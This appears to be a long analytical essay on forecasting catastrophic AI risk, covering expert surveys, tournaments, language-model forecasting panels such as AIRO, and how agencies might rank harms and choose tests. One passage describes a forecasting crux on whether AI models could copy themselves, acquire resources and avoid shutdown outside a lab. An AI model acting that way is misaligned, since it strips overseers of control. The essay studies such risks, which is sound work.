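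The AI Digest readers also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for biological, chemical and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI treats this as evidence that the readers underestimated how much AI helps non-experts. That seems too strong, since the question was about how a company would classify its models, and companies were adding safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out meaningful help to non-experts. When Active Site measured that help in summer 2025, it was smaller than forecasters expected.

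Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared many groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Todd, a writer on AI, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

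Todd also forecasts for LEAP, the panel that produced the Wave 9 estimates of catastrophe. Todd predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average forecast. AI reached 53% a year before that. This is a reason to expect LEAP's dates for new capabilities to be too late, but it is little evidence about the panel's estimates of the harm that would follow.

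Forecasts of practical effects had more mixed results. Todd reports that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. They underestimated AI companies' revenue, however. The AI Digest readers predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together reach $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. We therefore can't conclude that forecasters generally exaggerate how useful AI is. The evidence that they overestimated its practical help comes from one trial of beginners in a laboratory.

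### A cyberattack that did not happen

Forecasts of actual harm are much harder to find. One example is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), which covered critical infrastructure in 19 of the world's largest economies between 19 December 2025 and 1 July 2026. The final forecast from 67 forecasters was 4%, and the event did not happen.

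A two-hour outage or losses of more than $1 million could have met the threshold, and AI-written phishing messages could have counted as substantial use of AI. Such an attack would have been far smaller than the catastrophes in the expert surveys. The organisers also needed public reports that the attackers had used AI and had links to a state, so the question would have resolved as "no" if the use of AI in a successful attack had stayed secret.

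The 4% forecast earned an excellent Brier score of 0.0016 because the event did not happen, but the platform recorded it just before the question closed, when almost no time remained for an attack. Even if forecasters had said 4% at the start, six months without an attack would have been only 1.2 times as likely under that forecast as under a forecast of 20%.

### Why the errors do not cancel

AI matched the virologists years before most forecasters expected, but it seems to have helped beginners less than they expected. These errors would cancel out only by coincidence, so the original estimates of epidemic risk may not hold.

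Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster in early 2025 gave AI a 10% chance of matching the virologists by 2028. The forecaster put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.5% if it did and 0.2% if it did not. The overall risk was then

0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.33%

AI has now matched the virologists, so the forecaster's estimate of the risk rises to 1.5% unless the forecaster also changes that conditional estimate. To keep the total at 0.33%, the forecaster would have to decide that nine-tenths of the expected increase was a mistake.

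The trial's results are too uncertain to justify such a precise correction. Suppose the forecaster had expected models to multiply novices' success by 2.25, and that risk rises in proportion to the extra success. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks would then reduce the 1.5% to about 0.5%, still above the original 0.33%. Across their 95% range of 0.69 to 2.35, the result would vary from 0.2%, if AI adds no risk, to 1.6%.

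The errors may also change in different ways over time. AI has already passed the virology test, and newer models are unlikely to do worse on it, but they could help novices more as their advice improves and people learn to use them. METR adds in its post that trials may underestimate what models can do in the real world, since many participants are slow to learn to use them well. A correction that fits 2025 models could therefore be wrong for the epidemic risk in 2028. It could also be wrong for other users. In Righetti's model, science graduates and trained biologists account for most of the risk from lone attackers, and they may get more from an AI system's technical advice than the beginners in the trial did.

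Even perfect forecasts of test scores and laboratory success would leave out whether anyone tries to start an epidemic, whether the police stop them and whether the disease spreads. Parry and colleagues found that the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. But these 15 still disagreed widely about the risk, with the middle half of their estimates running from 0.01% to 0.725%, a range of more than 70-fold.

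In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 were also all close to zero. The tournament's next large set of questions will resolve in 2030. Researchers can then check whether participants who forecast well over eight years hold different views about catastrophe from those who did not.

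## Language models in place of expert panels

Risk models contain more quantities than a human panel can estimate. SaferAI's human panel covered only one of the nine attacks in its cyber study, a ransomware attack. Lorenz and Fritz point out that NUREG-1150, the reactor study, took several hundred experts and several years. AI systems change too quickly for a process that slow. Some researchers therefore put the same questions to a language-model panel, in which several AI models, or one model given several expert roles, answer in place of human experts.

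When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study this way, each run took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 or $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. At those prices, an analyst can rerun a study every week, or whenever someone disputes an assumption.

### How a simulated panel works

Lorenz and Fritz's method, Scalable Delphi, closely follows the human procedure. A program gives each of five copies of a model a different role, such as an analyst who takes malware apart in an antivirus laboratory. Every copy reads the same briefing and separately writes an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons. Another copy, acting as the coordinator, summarizes the answers, and the five answer again. The program then takes the mean or median of their final estimates.

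Giving a model different expert roles adds little variety to its estimates. In the ransomware study, estimates from different roles on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points before the summary and 0.5 after it. Estimates from the same role on two different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. In another test, replacing the five specialists with five identical superforecasters changed the estimates by only 2 or 3 points. Five roles on one model are therefore closer to one expert answering five times than to five experts. Lorenz and Fritz advise judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and by disagreement between models, because the final spread is too narrow.

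### Filling in hidden test scores

Nobody knows the probability that a given attack would succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panel on known numbers. They took the published success rates of AI agents on three sets of hacking tasks, hid one rate at a time, and had the panel estimate it from the remaining rates and from descriptions of the agents and tasks.

| Test | Correlation with true rates (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) | Average error, in percentage points | Error from guessing the other agents' average |
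|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

Memorised scores don't explain these results. When the researchers asked the models to recall the Cybench rates without context, the errors were 2.7 to 4.2 times as large.

The BountyBench correlations are less impressive than they look. The agents fixed between 25% and 90% of the software flaws but found at most 12.5% of them, so simply guessing the average for each type of task would give a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the panel's correlation was 0.71.

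Most of the skill also depended on being able to identify the AI agents. Without the agents' names and the task descriptions, the correlations for Cybench and CyberGym fell below zero. Guessing near the average produces negative correlations, because leaving out a high scorer lowers the average of the rest. Restoring only the task descriptions barely helped. The models had rough information about how AI systems rank against one another, which helps predict test scores but not how many criminals will use those systems. The largest error on CyberGym came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had been shown, and risk estimates usually concern AI systems of that kind.

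### The same questions put to people and models

In SaferAI's malware pilot, the two groups of human experts differed from each other by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5 points of the more worried group's, on average, while Opus 4.1's were about 13 points higher. The human groups are an easy standard to meet because they were small and divided. The gap between the models and the humans was largest on a puzzle called Unbreakable. The human experts had noticed that it was easier than its long solving time suggested and answered 30–39%, while the models answered 51–61%.

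In the ransomware study, the models' probability estimates were again close to the experts', but their count estimates were not. The table gives the final medians for an AI system that could solve the hardest test tasks.

| | Without AI | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |

Both models listed the same limits on growth, such as police action and a crowded ransomware market. Their written reasons don't explain why one predicted nearly three times as many attackers and the other more than 17 times as many.

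SaferAI had also run its own simulated experts alongside its human panel. Murray and colleagues report that these matched the humans on probabilities but often predicted much smaller increases in the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. Their ranges were also narrower, especially for the most capable AI. An analyst can't simply adjust for this bias, because in Lorenz and Fritz's version Opus 4.1 erred in the opposite direction. The bias weakens SaferAI's results for its nine risk models, which used estimates from simulated experts. A human specialist checked those estimates for implausible values, but this check could miss a plausible value that was several times too low.

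Most roles in both model panels misread the ambiguous question that Lorenz and Fritz later reworded. According to the ransomware briefing, 30% of victims pay and the average payment is $550,000. The human experts based their estimates on the $550,000, as SaferAI intended, but four of the five roles in each model panel multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. Because models from rival companies made the same mistake, agreement between them would have been poor evidence that they were right.

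Discussion then made one panel worse. The only Opus role that had started from $550,000 cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after the summary, saying it was an outlier. Dalkey's students had moved towards the group similarly. The corresponding GPT-5.1 role kept its answer and correctly identified the cause of the disagreement.

The $165,000 did not appear in the reasons that the Opus roles gave the panel. Lorenz and Fritz found it only in the model's longer reasoning logs. Advocates of model panels say that anyone can inspect the reasons behind an estimate, but organisers would need to keep those logs as well for that to be true.

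### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a continuously running panel of four leading AI models whose forecasts appear on a public dashboard. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web every week, chooses sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The dashboard shows the median forecast. Unlike participants in a Delphi study, the models do not exchange reasons.

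The institute picks the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, and allows only one from each model family. At launch, the four models came from only two companies: OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro) and Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5).

The questions cover periods from six months to the end of the century. Some are about a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, either from any cause or with AI as the immediate cause. Others are about humans losing control of their future because of AI, or the total harm from human-caused epidemics, cyberattacks and misaligned AI. For these totals, damage can meet a threshold in place of deaths (for example, $220 billion instead of 100,000 deaths), so the forecasts cover both.

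The table compares AIRO's figures from 10 September 2026 with the median forecasts that the institute's human experts gave in May and June. The two sets of questions were similar but not identical.

| Catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity | AIRO | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
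| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The four models' forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The human figures were online, where the models could find them, so the two sets of figures may not be independent, though the models clearly did not just copy them.

AIRO gives a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe in the first 12 months. The remaining 0.46% by the end of 2030 averages about 0.14% a year, 14 times the first year's risk. The increase may reflect a forecast that AI will become dangerous very quickly, or the models may give very low probabilities for any question about the near future. Each model's forecasts for every year in between would help distinguish these explanations.

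Unlike a single survey, a weekly forecast can change without any news about the risk, because the panel's membership changes as companies release better models. If a new model that answered 8% replaced Opus 5, the median for 2050 would rise from 6% to about 7%. The institute could separate the effect of a new panel from the effect of news by running the old and new panels side by side for a few weeks.

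AIRO also makes conditional forecasts. Each model predicts the highest score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then estimates the risks if the score turns out higher or lower than that. In September, the median prediction for 10 March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. As with the human surveys, this increase doesn't measure what the extra capability would cause. The Forecasting Research Institute describes automated forecasting as a supplement to human elicitation and calls its forecasts for different policies preliminary.

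### How well AI forecasts ordinary questions

The main reason to take AIRO seriously is AI's record on questions that have since resolved. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute also runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket, but the margin was too small to rule out luck.

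The superforecasters' answers date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of later questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to this in *Not So Fast* and adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone, although teams are more accurate. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but both objections are reasonable. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

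Metaculus compares humans and AI on the same questions at about the same time, which avoids the problem of old answers. It sets ten of its best human forecasters, called Pros, against a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems, or bots. For a question that resolves as yes, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

so a negative average means the Pros did better. The bots' average was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. In 2025 the bots had typically given about 18% less probability than the Pros to what happened. By this summer the difference was only 0.3%, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot.

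In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that he thinks AI systems are now close to top human forecasting performance. A year earlier, he had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. By August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.

### Questions without a market price

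Most of these questions are about the near future and come with plenty of data. In Metaculus' spring tournament, for instance, bots predicted Tesla's quarterly deliveries and the April price of petrol. On ForecastBench's platform questions, AI systems could also see the market's forecast. Good Judgment points out that an older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August and found that none reliably beat the market price. The superforecasters' median did not reliably beat it either, so this is no reason to prefer humans. However, the benchmark provides little evidence of how well AI forecasts when there is no good price to start from, as with an AI-enabled epidemic.

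Conditional questions are another weak point. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and seemed to misunderstand the idea, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a better test, but until it has results, nobody has shown that the models have the skill AIRO's conditional forecasts depend on.

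Cause and effect may be easier to study with AI than with people. An AI forecaster could estimate the risk for all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no conditions, then compare pairs that differ in only one condition. The institute is testing this approach with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, so they can measure the decision's true effect and compare it with the forecast. Alexander accepts that a game is easier to predict than the world, but the experiment could still show how much accuracy AI loses when it moves from ordinary forecasts to causal ones.

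A third difficulty, which AI models share with people, is forecasting AI progress. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems that year, and AI then solved one. Replacing the human forecasters with models would not have corrected that error.

### One answer from 241 models

The main objection to model panels is that their members learned from the same published opinions, so they may agree without adding evidence. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. AI researchers had answered the same question in an earlier survey.

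| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5–15.8% | 0–70% |

The models had no access to the web, but 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers probably reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how companies trained the models, and are unlikely to be independent judgments. Newer models agreed even more closely than older ones.

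A formula from statistics shows how little a large panel adds if its members make the same mistakes. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ, their average is only as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, AIRO's four models are worth 1.6 independent forecasters, and Kauk's 241 models are worth only 2.0. Nobody has measured the correlation for questions about catastrophe, so 0.5 is just an illustration. On ordinary questions, a large panel can even do harm. In the summer Metaculus tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the ten best, as Wilson reports.

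Agreement alone doesn't prove that the models are copying, because 241 people measuring the same table would also get similar answers. Kauk's question is much vaguer than most in a risk model. It has no end date, and the models almost never chose deliberate misuse as the main cause, so their 10% can't be used to estimate the risk of an AI-enabled epidemic.

### Telling an echo from a judgment

Defenders of model panels can reply that human experts also read one another's papers, and that a panel doesn't need independent evidence to be useful. A model that combines the published evidence better than any one specialist would still improve an estimate. The models' results on ordinary questions suggest that they can combine evidence well, at least where there is plenty of it. But they lack the unpublished knowledge that some human experts have.

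A stronger version of the reply is that the models respond to new evidence. Lorenz and Fritz tested this with a study in which specialists had estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea level. After they added measurements made since 2018 to the briefing, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. For the year 2300 under high warming, the median fell from 1,178 mm to 941 mm. However, the new measurements differed from the earlier trend by only a few tenths of a millimetre, less than their margin of error. A lower estimate may be reasonable if the panel had expected faster melting by now, but Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the size of the change was right. A useful control would be adding equally long but irrelevant evidence to see whether the estimates still moved.

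Models can also answer hundreds of related questions without tiring, which makes coherence tests easy to run. For example, a model's probability of an AI catastrophe should never exceed its probability of a catastrophe from any cause. A model that repeats popular numbers from different sources should fail such tests more often than one whose estimates reflect a consistent view of the world. But a company could train a model to give consistent answers without making them more accurate.

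More direct experiments could test whether models are reasoning or repeating experts' estimates. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates and checking whether their answers change. Researchers could more cheaply give copies of a model the same evidence plus an invented expert survey, with a median of 1% for some copies and 30% for others. If the answers closely followed the invented medians, the model would mostly be repeating experts. Human experts could take the same test, since they may follow surveys too.

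Forecasts of unpublished experiments would be even more informative. Before researchers publish the results of a new trial of AI help in the laboratory, organisers could ask a model panel and a human panel to predict them, as Parry and colleagues did with human forecasters. If the models predicted the results of many such trials better than the humans did, their estimates would deserve more weight on the laboratory steps of a risk model. The organisers could also measure how often models from different companies made the same errors, and so replace the invented correlation of 0.5 with a measured one.

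AIRO's forecasts allow a simple check in March 2027. If the capabilities index is well above 176, the models that forecast a higher risk given a higher score should raise their estimates by about as much as those forecasts implied, unless other news suggests a lower risk. The institute would need to put the question to the same four models, because new ones never made those conditional forecasts.

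## What expert disagreement means for priorities

A government or company that can pay for only a few tests has to choose which harm to examine first. For harms with no record of incidents, expert estimates are often the only numbers it has, and these may differ a hundredfold. How it should respond depends on why the experts disagree. Its ranking of the harms can also depend on how it combines the estimates.

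### Why experts disagree

Experts who give different probabilities may have read the question differently, seen different evidence, drawn different conclusions from the same evidence or started from different assumptions. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, uses a similar list but adds moral premises. Moral premises can change priorities even when people agree on every probability, because one person may want to reduce the average number of deaths and another may want to avoid the worst case.

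Discussion works best on disagreements caused by misreading the question, and even a short question can be misread. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 17%, because at least one of the six sides has a star. It is 33% if the sides you have seen are representative, and it could be as high as 67%, because all three unseen sides could have stars. Three people with the same evidence could therefore give three different answers to a loosely worded question about the star.

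Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suspects that some disagreement about AI risk is of this kind. One person who says 25% may have a lot of evidence, a quarter of which points to catastrophe. Another may think that almost nothing is known and that the little evidence available runs three to one against. Lohn would ask experts to rate the strength of the evidence for the outcome and the strength of the evidence against it separately. The two ratings would help an organiser find the people whose views a new test could change most, although nobody can check how much ignorance an expert ought to admit.

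Experts can also share evidence, such as a virologist's experience of failed experiments. They cannot share all of it, because some is secret and some is too dangerous to discuss, like the arguments about pathogens that the 2022 tournament left out.

Experts can see the same evidence and still draw different conclusions about harm. Two experts can read Active Site's laboratory trial and disagree about whether poor manual skill or bad advice held the beginners back. SaferAI's two discussion groups saw the same hacking puzzles and reached opposite conclusions. Discussion can clarify exactly where experts disagree, but resolving the disagreement usually takes another experiment.

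Starting assumptions are the hardest to change. The economist Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who begin with the same probabilities and know one another's current probabilities cannot disagree. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical starting probabilities is doubtful in practice. One expert may start from the absence of any deliberate epidemic in modern times, and another from the tendency of powerful technologies to become cheap. Neither can cite a fact that proves their own starting point right.

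### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested how far discussion could resolve disagreement about AI risk. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, with 22 participants (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two of them domain experts. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who were worried about AI.

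The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The participants read background material, argued on a forum and held one-to-one video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

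| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
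| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap shrank from 250-fold to about 170-fold, partly for reasons that had little to do with the discussion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because the public and policymakers were responding to AI risk better than expected in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4.

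Misunderstanding was probably not the main problem, because each group could summarise most of the other's arguments. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summaries left out one of the concerned group's arguments, that humanity would survive only if many things went right. The sceptics held almost the reverse view, that extinction would require many things to go wrong. Eight weeks of argument did not change which outcome each group treated as the default.

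The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the few dozen most promising, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. The strongest crux was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 1% if it happened.

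Rosenberg and colleagues measured a crux by comparing every sceptic with every concerned participant. For the METR question, the middle pair was Blake and Yael (both pseudonyms).

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the METR finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe by 2100, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
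| Catastrophe, if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The finding would push Blake and Yael further apart, and they would converge only if it failed to appear. Combining their two estimates, Rosenberg and colleagues gave the finding a 22% chance. They calculated that the answer would on average close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points. (A plain weighted average of the two possible gaps gives 1.0.)

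Yael would expect no convergence on average. Yael puts the chance of the finding at 31.5%, and at that probability the average future gap is 22.7 points, the same as now, because a consistent forecaster cannot expect new evidence to move their estimate in a known direction. The expected convergence comes entirely from the possibility that Yael has overestimated the chance of the finding, so it depends on who is right about AI's abilities in 2030, which discussion alone cannot settle.

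The 5% figure may understate how much of the disagreement near-term events could explain, because participants did not say how they would respond if several surprising things happened together. The two groups' most informative questions hardly overlapped. Sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power, while the concerned group cared most about alignment research. For both groups, the near-term question that would shift beliefs most was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

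*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion also failed to move either side materially in the institute's larger 2022 tournament. Scholars who have taken part in adversarial collaborations report somewhat more movement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% described a change of belief, 24% described no change and 41% said it was complicated. But scholars can often test their disagreement by running a study together, which is impossible for extinction by 2100.

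The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, and it asked them about something much more extreme than an epidemic. In the 2025 biological survey, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers. A similar project on epidemics might therefore make more progress, particularly if participants were asked which laboratory trial or DNA-screening test would change their estimates.

### How averaging can decide the ranking

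When disagreement remains, someone has to combine the experts' answers. In an invented example, five experts put the yearly chance of an AI-enabled epidemic, which would kill 100,000 people, at 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. Five other experts put the yearly chance of an AI-enabled attack on a power grid, which would kill 10,000, at 4%, 5%, 5%, 6% and 7%.

| Rule | Epidemic | Expected deaths a year | Grid attack | Expected deaths a year |
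|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.3% | 300 | 5% | 500 |
| Geometric mean | 0.24% | 240 | 5.3% | 530 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.28% | 1,280 | 5.4% | 540 |

The grid attack ranks first by the median and the geometric mean, but the epidemic ranks first by the arithmetic mean. The choice of average barely affects the estimate for the grid attack, because those experts nearly agree, but it changes the epidemic's expected deaths fivefold.

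An agency that wants to minimise expected deaths has reason to use the arithmetic mean, but 78% of the epidemic's mean comes from the expert who said 5%. Without that answer, the mean falls to 0.35%, or about 350 expected deaths, and the grid attack ranks first again.

The same argument arises over real estimates. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and argued that "means are misleading" when uncertain probabilities span several orders of magnitude. Commenters disputed whether geometric or arithmetic means were the better default. An agency can rank the harms using each mean and, if any harm's rank changes, question the experts again before spending millions on the result.

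### Three rules for choosing a test

Suppose the agency can afford only one of two equally expensive tests, a trial of how much AI helps people with biological laboratory work or an evaluation of AI's ability to attack power grids. It could choose the test for the harm with the higher expected deaths, the test for the harm with the worst credible estimate, or the test whose result would most improve its decisions. Economists call this improvement the value of information.

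If the agency ranks by expected harm using the arithmetic mean, the biological trial comes first, by 1,280 deaths to 540. If it uses the median, the cyber evaluation ranks higher.

Guarding against the worst credible estimate also favours the biological trial. The highest estimates imply 5,000 deaths a year from epidemics and 700 from grid attacks. This rule protects the agency if the most worried expert is right, but it gives that expert great influence. A single expert who said 20% would quadruple the epidemic figure, so the agency needs a way to decide which estimates are credible before it sees which harm they would make the priority.

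To calculate the value of information, the agency has to say what it would do with the results. Suppose it is considering an emergency repair programme for power grids and compulsory screening of DNA orders to prevent epidemics. Each measure would halve the expected deaths from the threat it addresses. The agency measures the cost of each in lives the same money could save elsewhere.

| | Biological trial | Cyber evaluation |
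|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year, before the test | 1,280 | 540 |
| Cost of the safeguard, in lives | 100 | 300 |
| Alarming result: chance and expected deaths | 30%, 2,680 | 40%, 990 |
| Reassuring result: chance and expected deaths | 70%, 680 | 60%, 240 |

Without a trial, the agency should require DNA screening, which would save 640 lives at a cost of 100. After a reassuring trial, screening would still save 340 lives, so the agency should still require it. The trial therefore cannot change the decision and has no value for making it.

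Grid repairs would save 270 lives at a cost of 300, so without a test the agency should not pay for them. After an alarming evaluation they would save 495, and the agency would change its mind. The value of the evaluation is

0.4 × (495 − 300) = 78 lives a year

The agency should therefore introduce DNA screening now and spend its testing budget on the cyber evaluation, even though it expects epidemics to kill more people. The choice of average matters less here, because the agency would still choose the evaluation if it used medians and scaled the possible results to match. The biological trial would then be worth about 14 lives and the cyber evaluation about 63. Other invented numbers could reverse that choice, but the calculation shows why the most dangerous harm is not always the best one to study first.

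It also shows which disagreements matter. Screening is worthwhile if the yearly chance of an epidemic is above 0.2%, so whether the experts who said 1% or those who said 5% are right doesn't affect the decision to require it. One sceptic in the 2023 project made a similar point, writing that a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing most of humanity both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". The grid experts nearly agree, but their small disagreement matters because their estimates fall on both sides of the 6% at which repairs become worthwhile.

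Of the three rules, the value of information seems the best guide to choosing tests, but it is the easiest to misuse. An agency that has already made up its mind will give every test a value of zero, even if the agency is wrong. The calculation also leaves out decisions that nobody has thought of yet and decisions by others, such as an AI company that might strengthen its safeguards after a biological trial. Rosenberg and colleagues used the same term for how much an answer would change a person's beliefs. That is a different quantity, because a result can change many beliefs without changing what anybody does.

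### The case against using the numbers

These calculations are only as reliable as the probabilities they use. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster has three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

Forecasters can estimate some risks from past events, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles humanity losing control of a superintelligent AI. They can also use a reliable theory. Astronomers, for example, estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and using physics to work out the damage, but no comparable theory covers technology and politics. Forecasters of AI catastrophe are therefore left with personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament and found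 mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

They argue that a good track record does not make such forecasts trustworthy, because it is weak evidence of accuracy on rare events. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a second who is just as good except for never giving a probability below 1%. Telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule and a trillion under the Brier score.

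Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different sets of questions, which makes the small difference in skill hard to distinguish from luck. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Researchers could therefore detect a tendency to overestimate rare events in general, but not a tendency to overestimate the risk from AI in particular.

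Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that averaging forecasts helps, because forecasters may share a bias. For instance, people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They add that officials often turn the numbers back into vague feelings. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

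Their deepest objection is political. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they can examine, and "an expert guessed 10%" does not qualify. They want governments to choose policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, including negligible ones. They do not object to companies using forecasts privately, or to forecasts of test scores and economic effects.

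Peppin and colleagues, including Kapoor, made the more practical demand in their 2024 review of biological risk that researchers study the whole process from an idea to a released pathogen, with proper control groups and realistic tasks, and concentrate on AI tools built for biology. The Active Site trial has since supplied some of that evidence. But someone has to choose which step to test next, and that involves judging where AI might matter most.

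In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger defends forecasting by saying that officials who debate these risks already assume they are large enough to matter, but seldom state the assumption. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that stated probabilities let others hold forecasters to account and can complement scenario planning.

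This reply shows that refusing to give a number still involves a judgment, but not that the stated number is any good, and readers can trust a precise figure more than they should. However, Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on unstated estimates. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a forecast about an unprecedented event. A reader commenting on their essay asked why uncertainty should count against restrictions but not against that claim.

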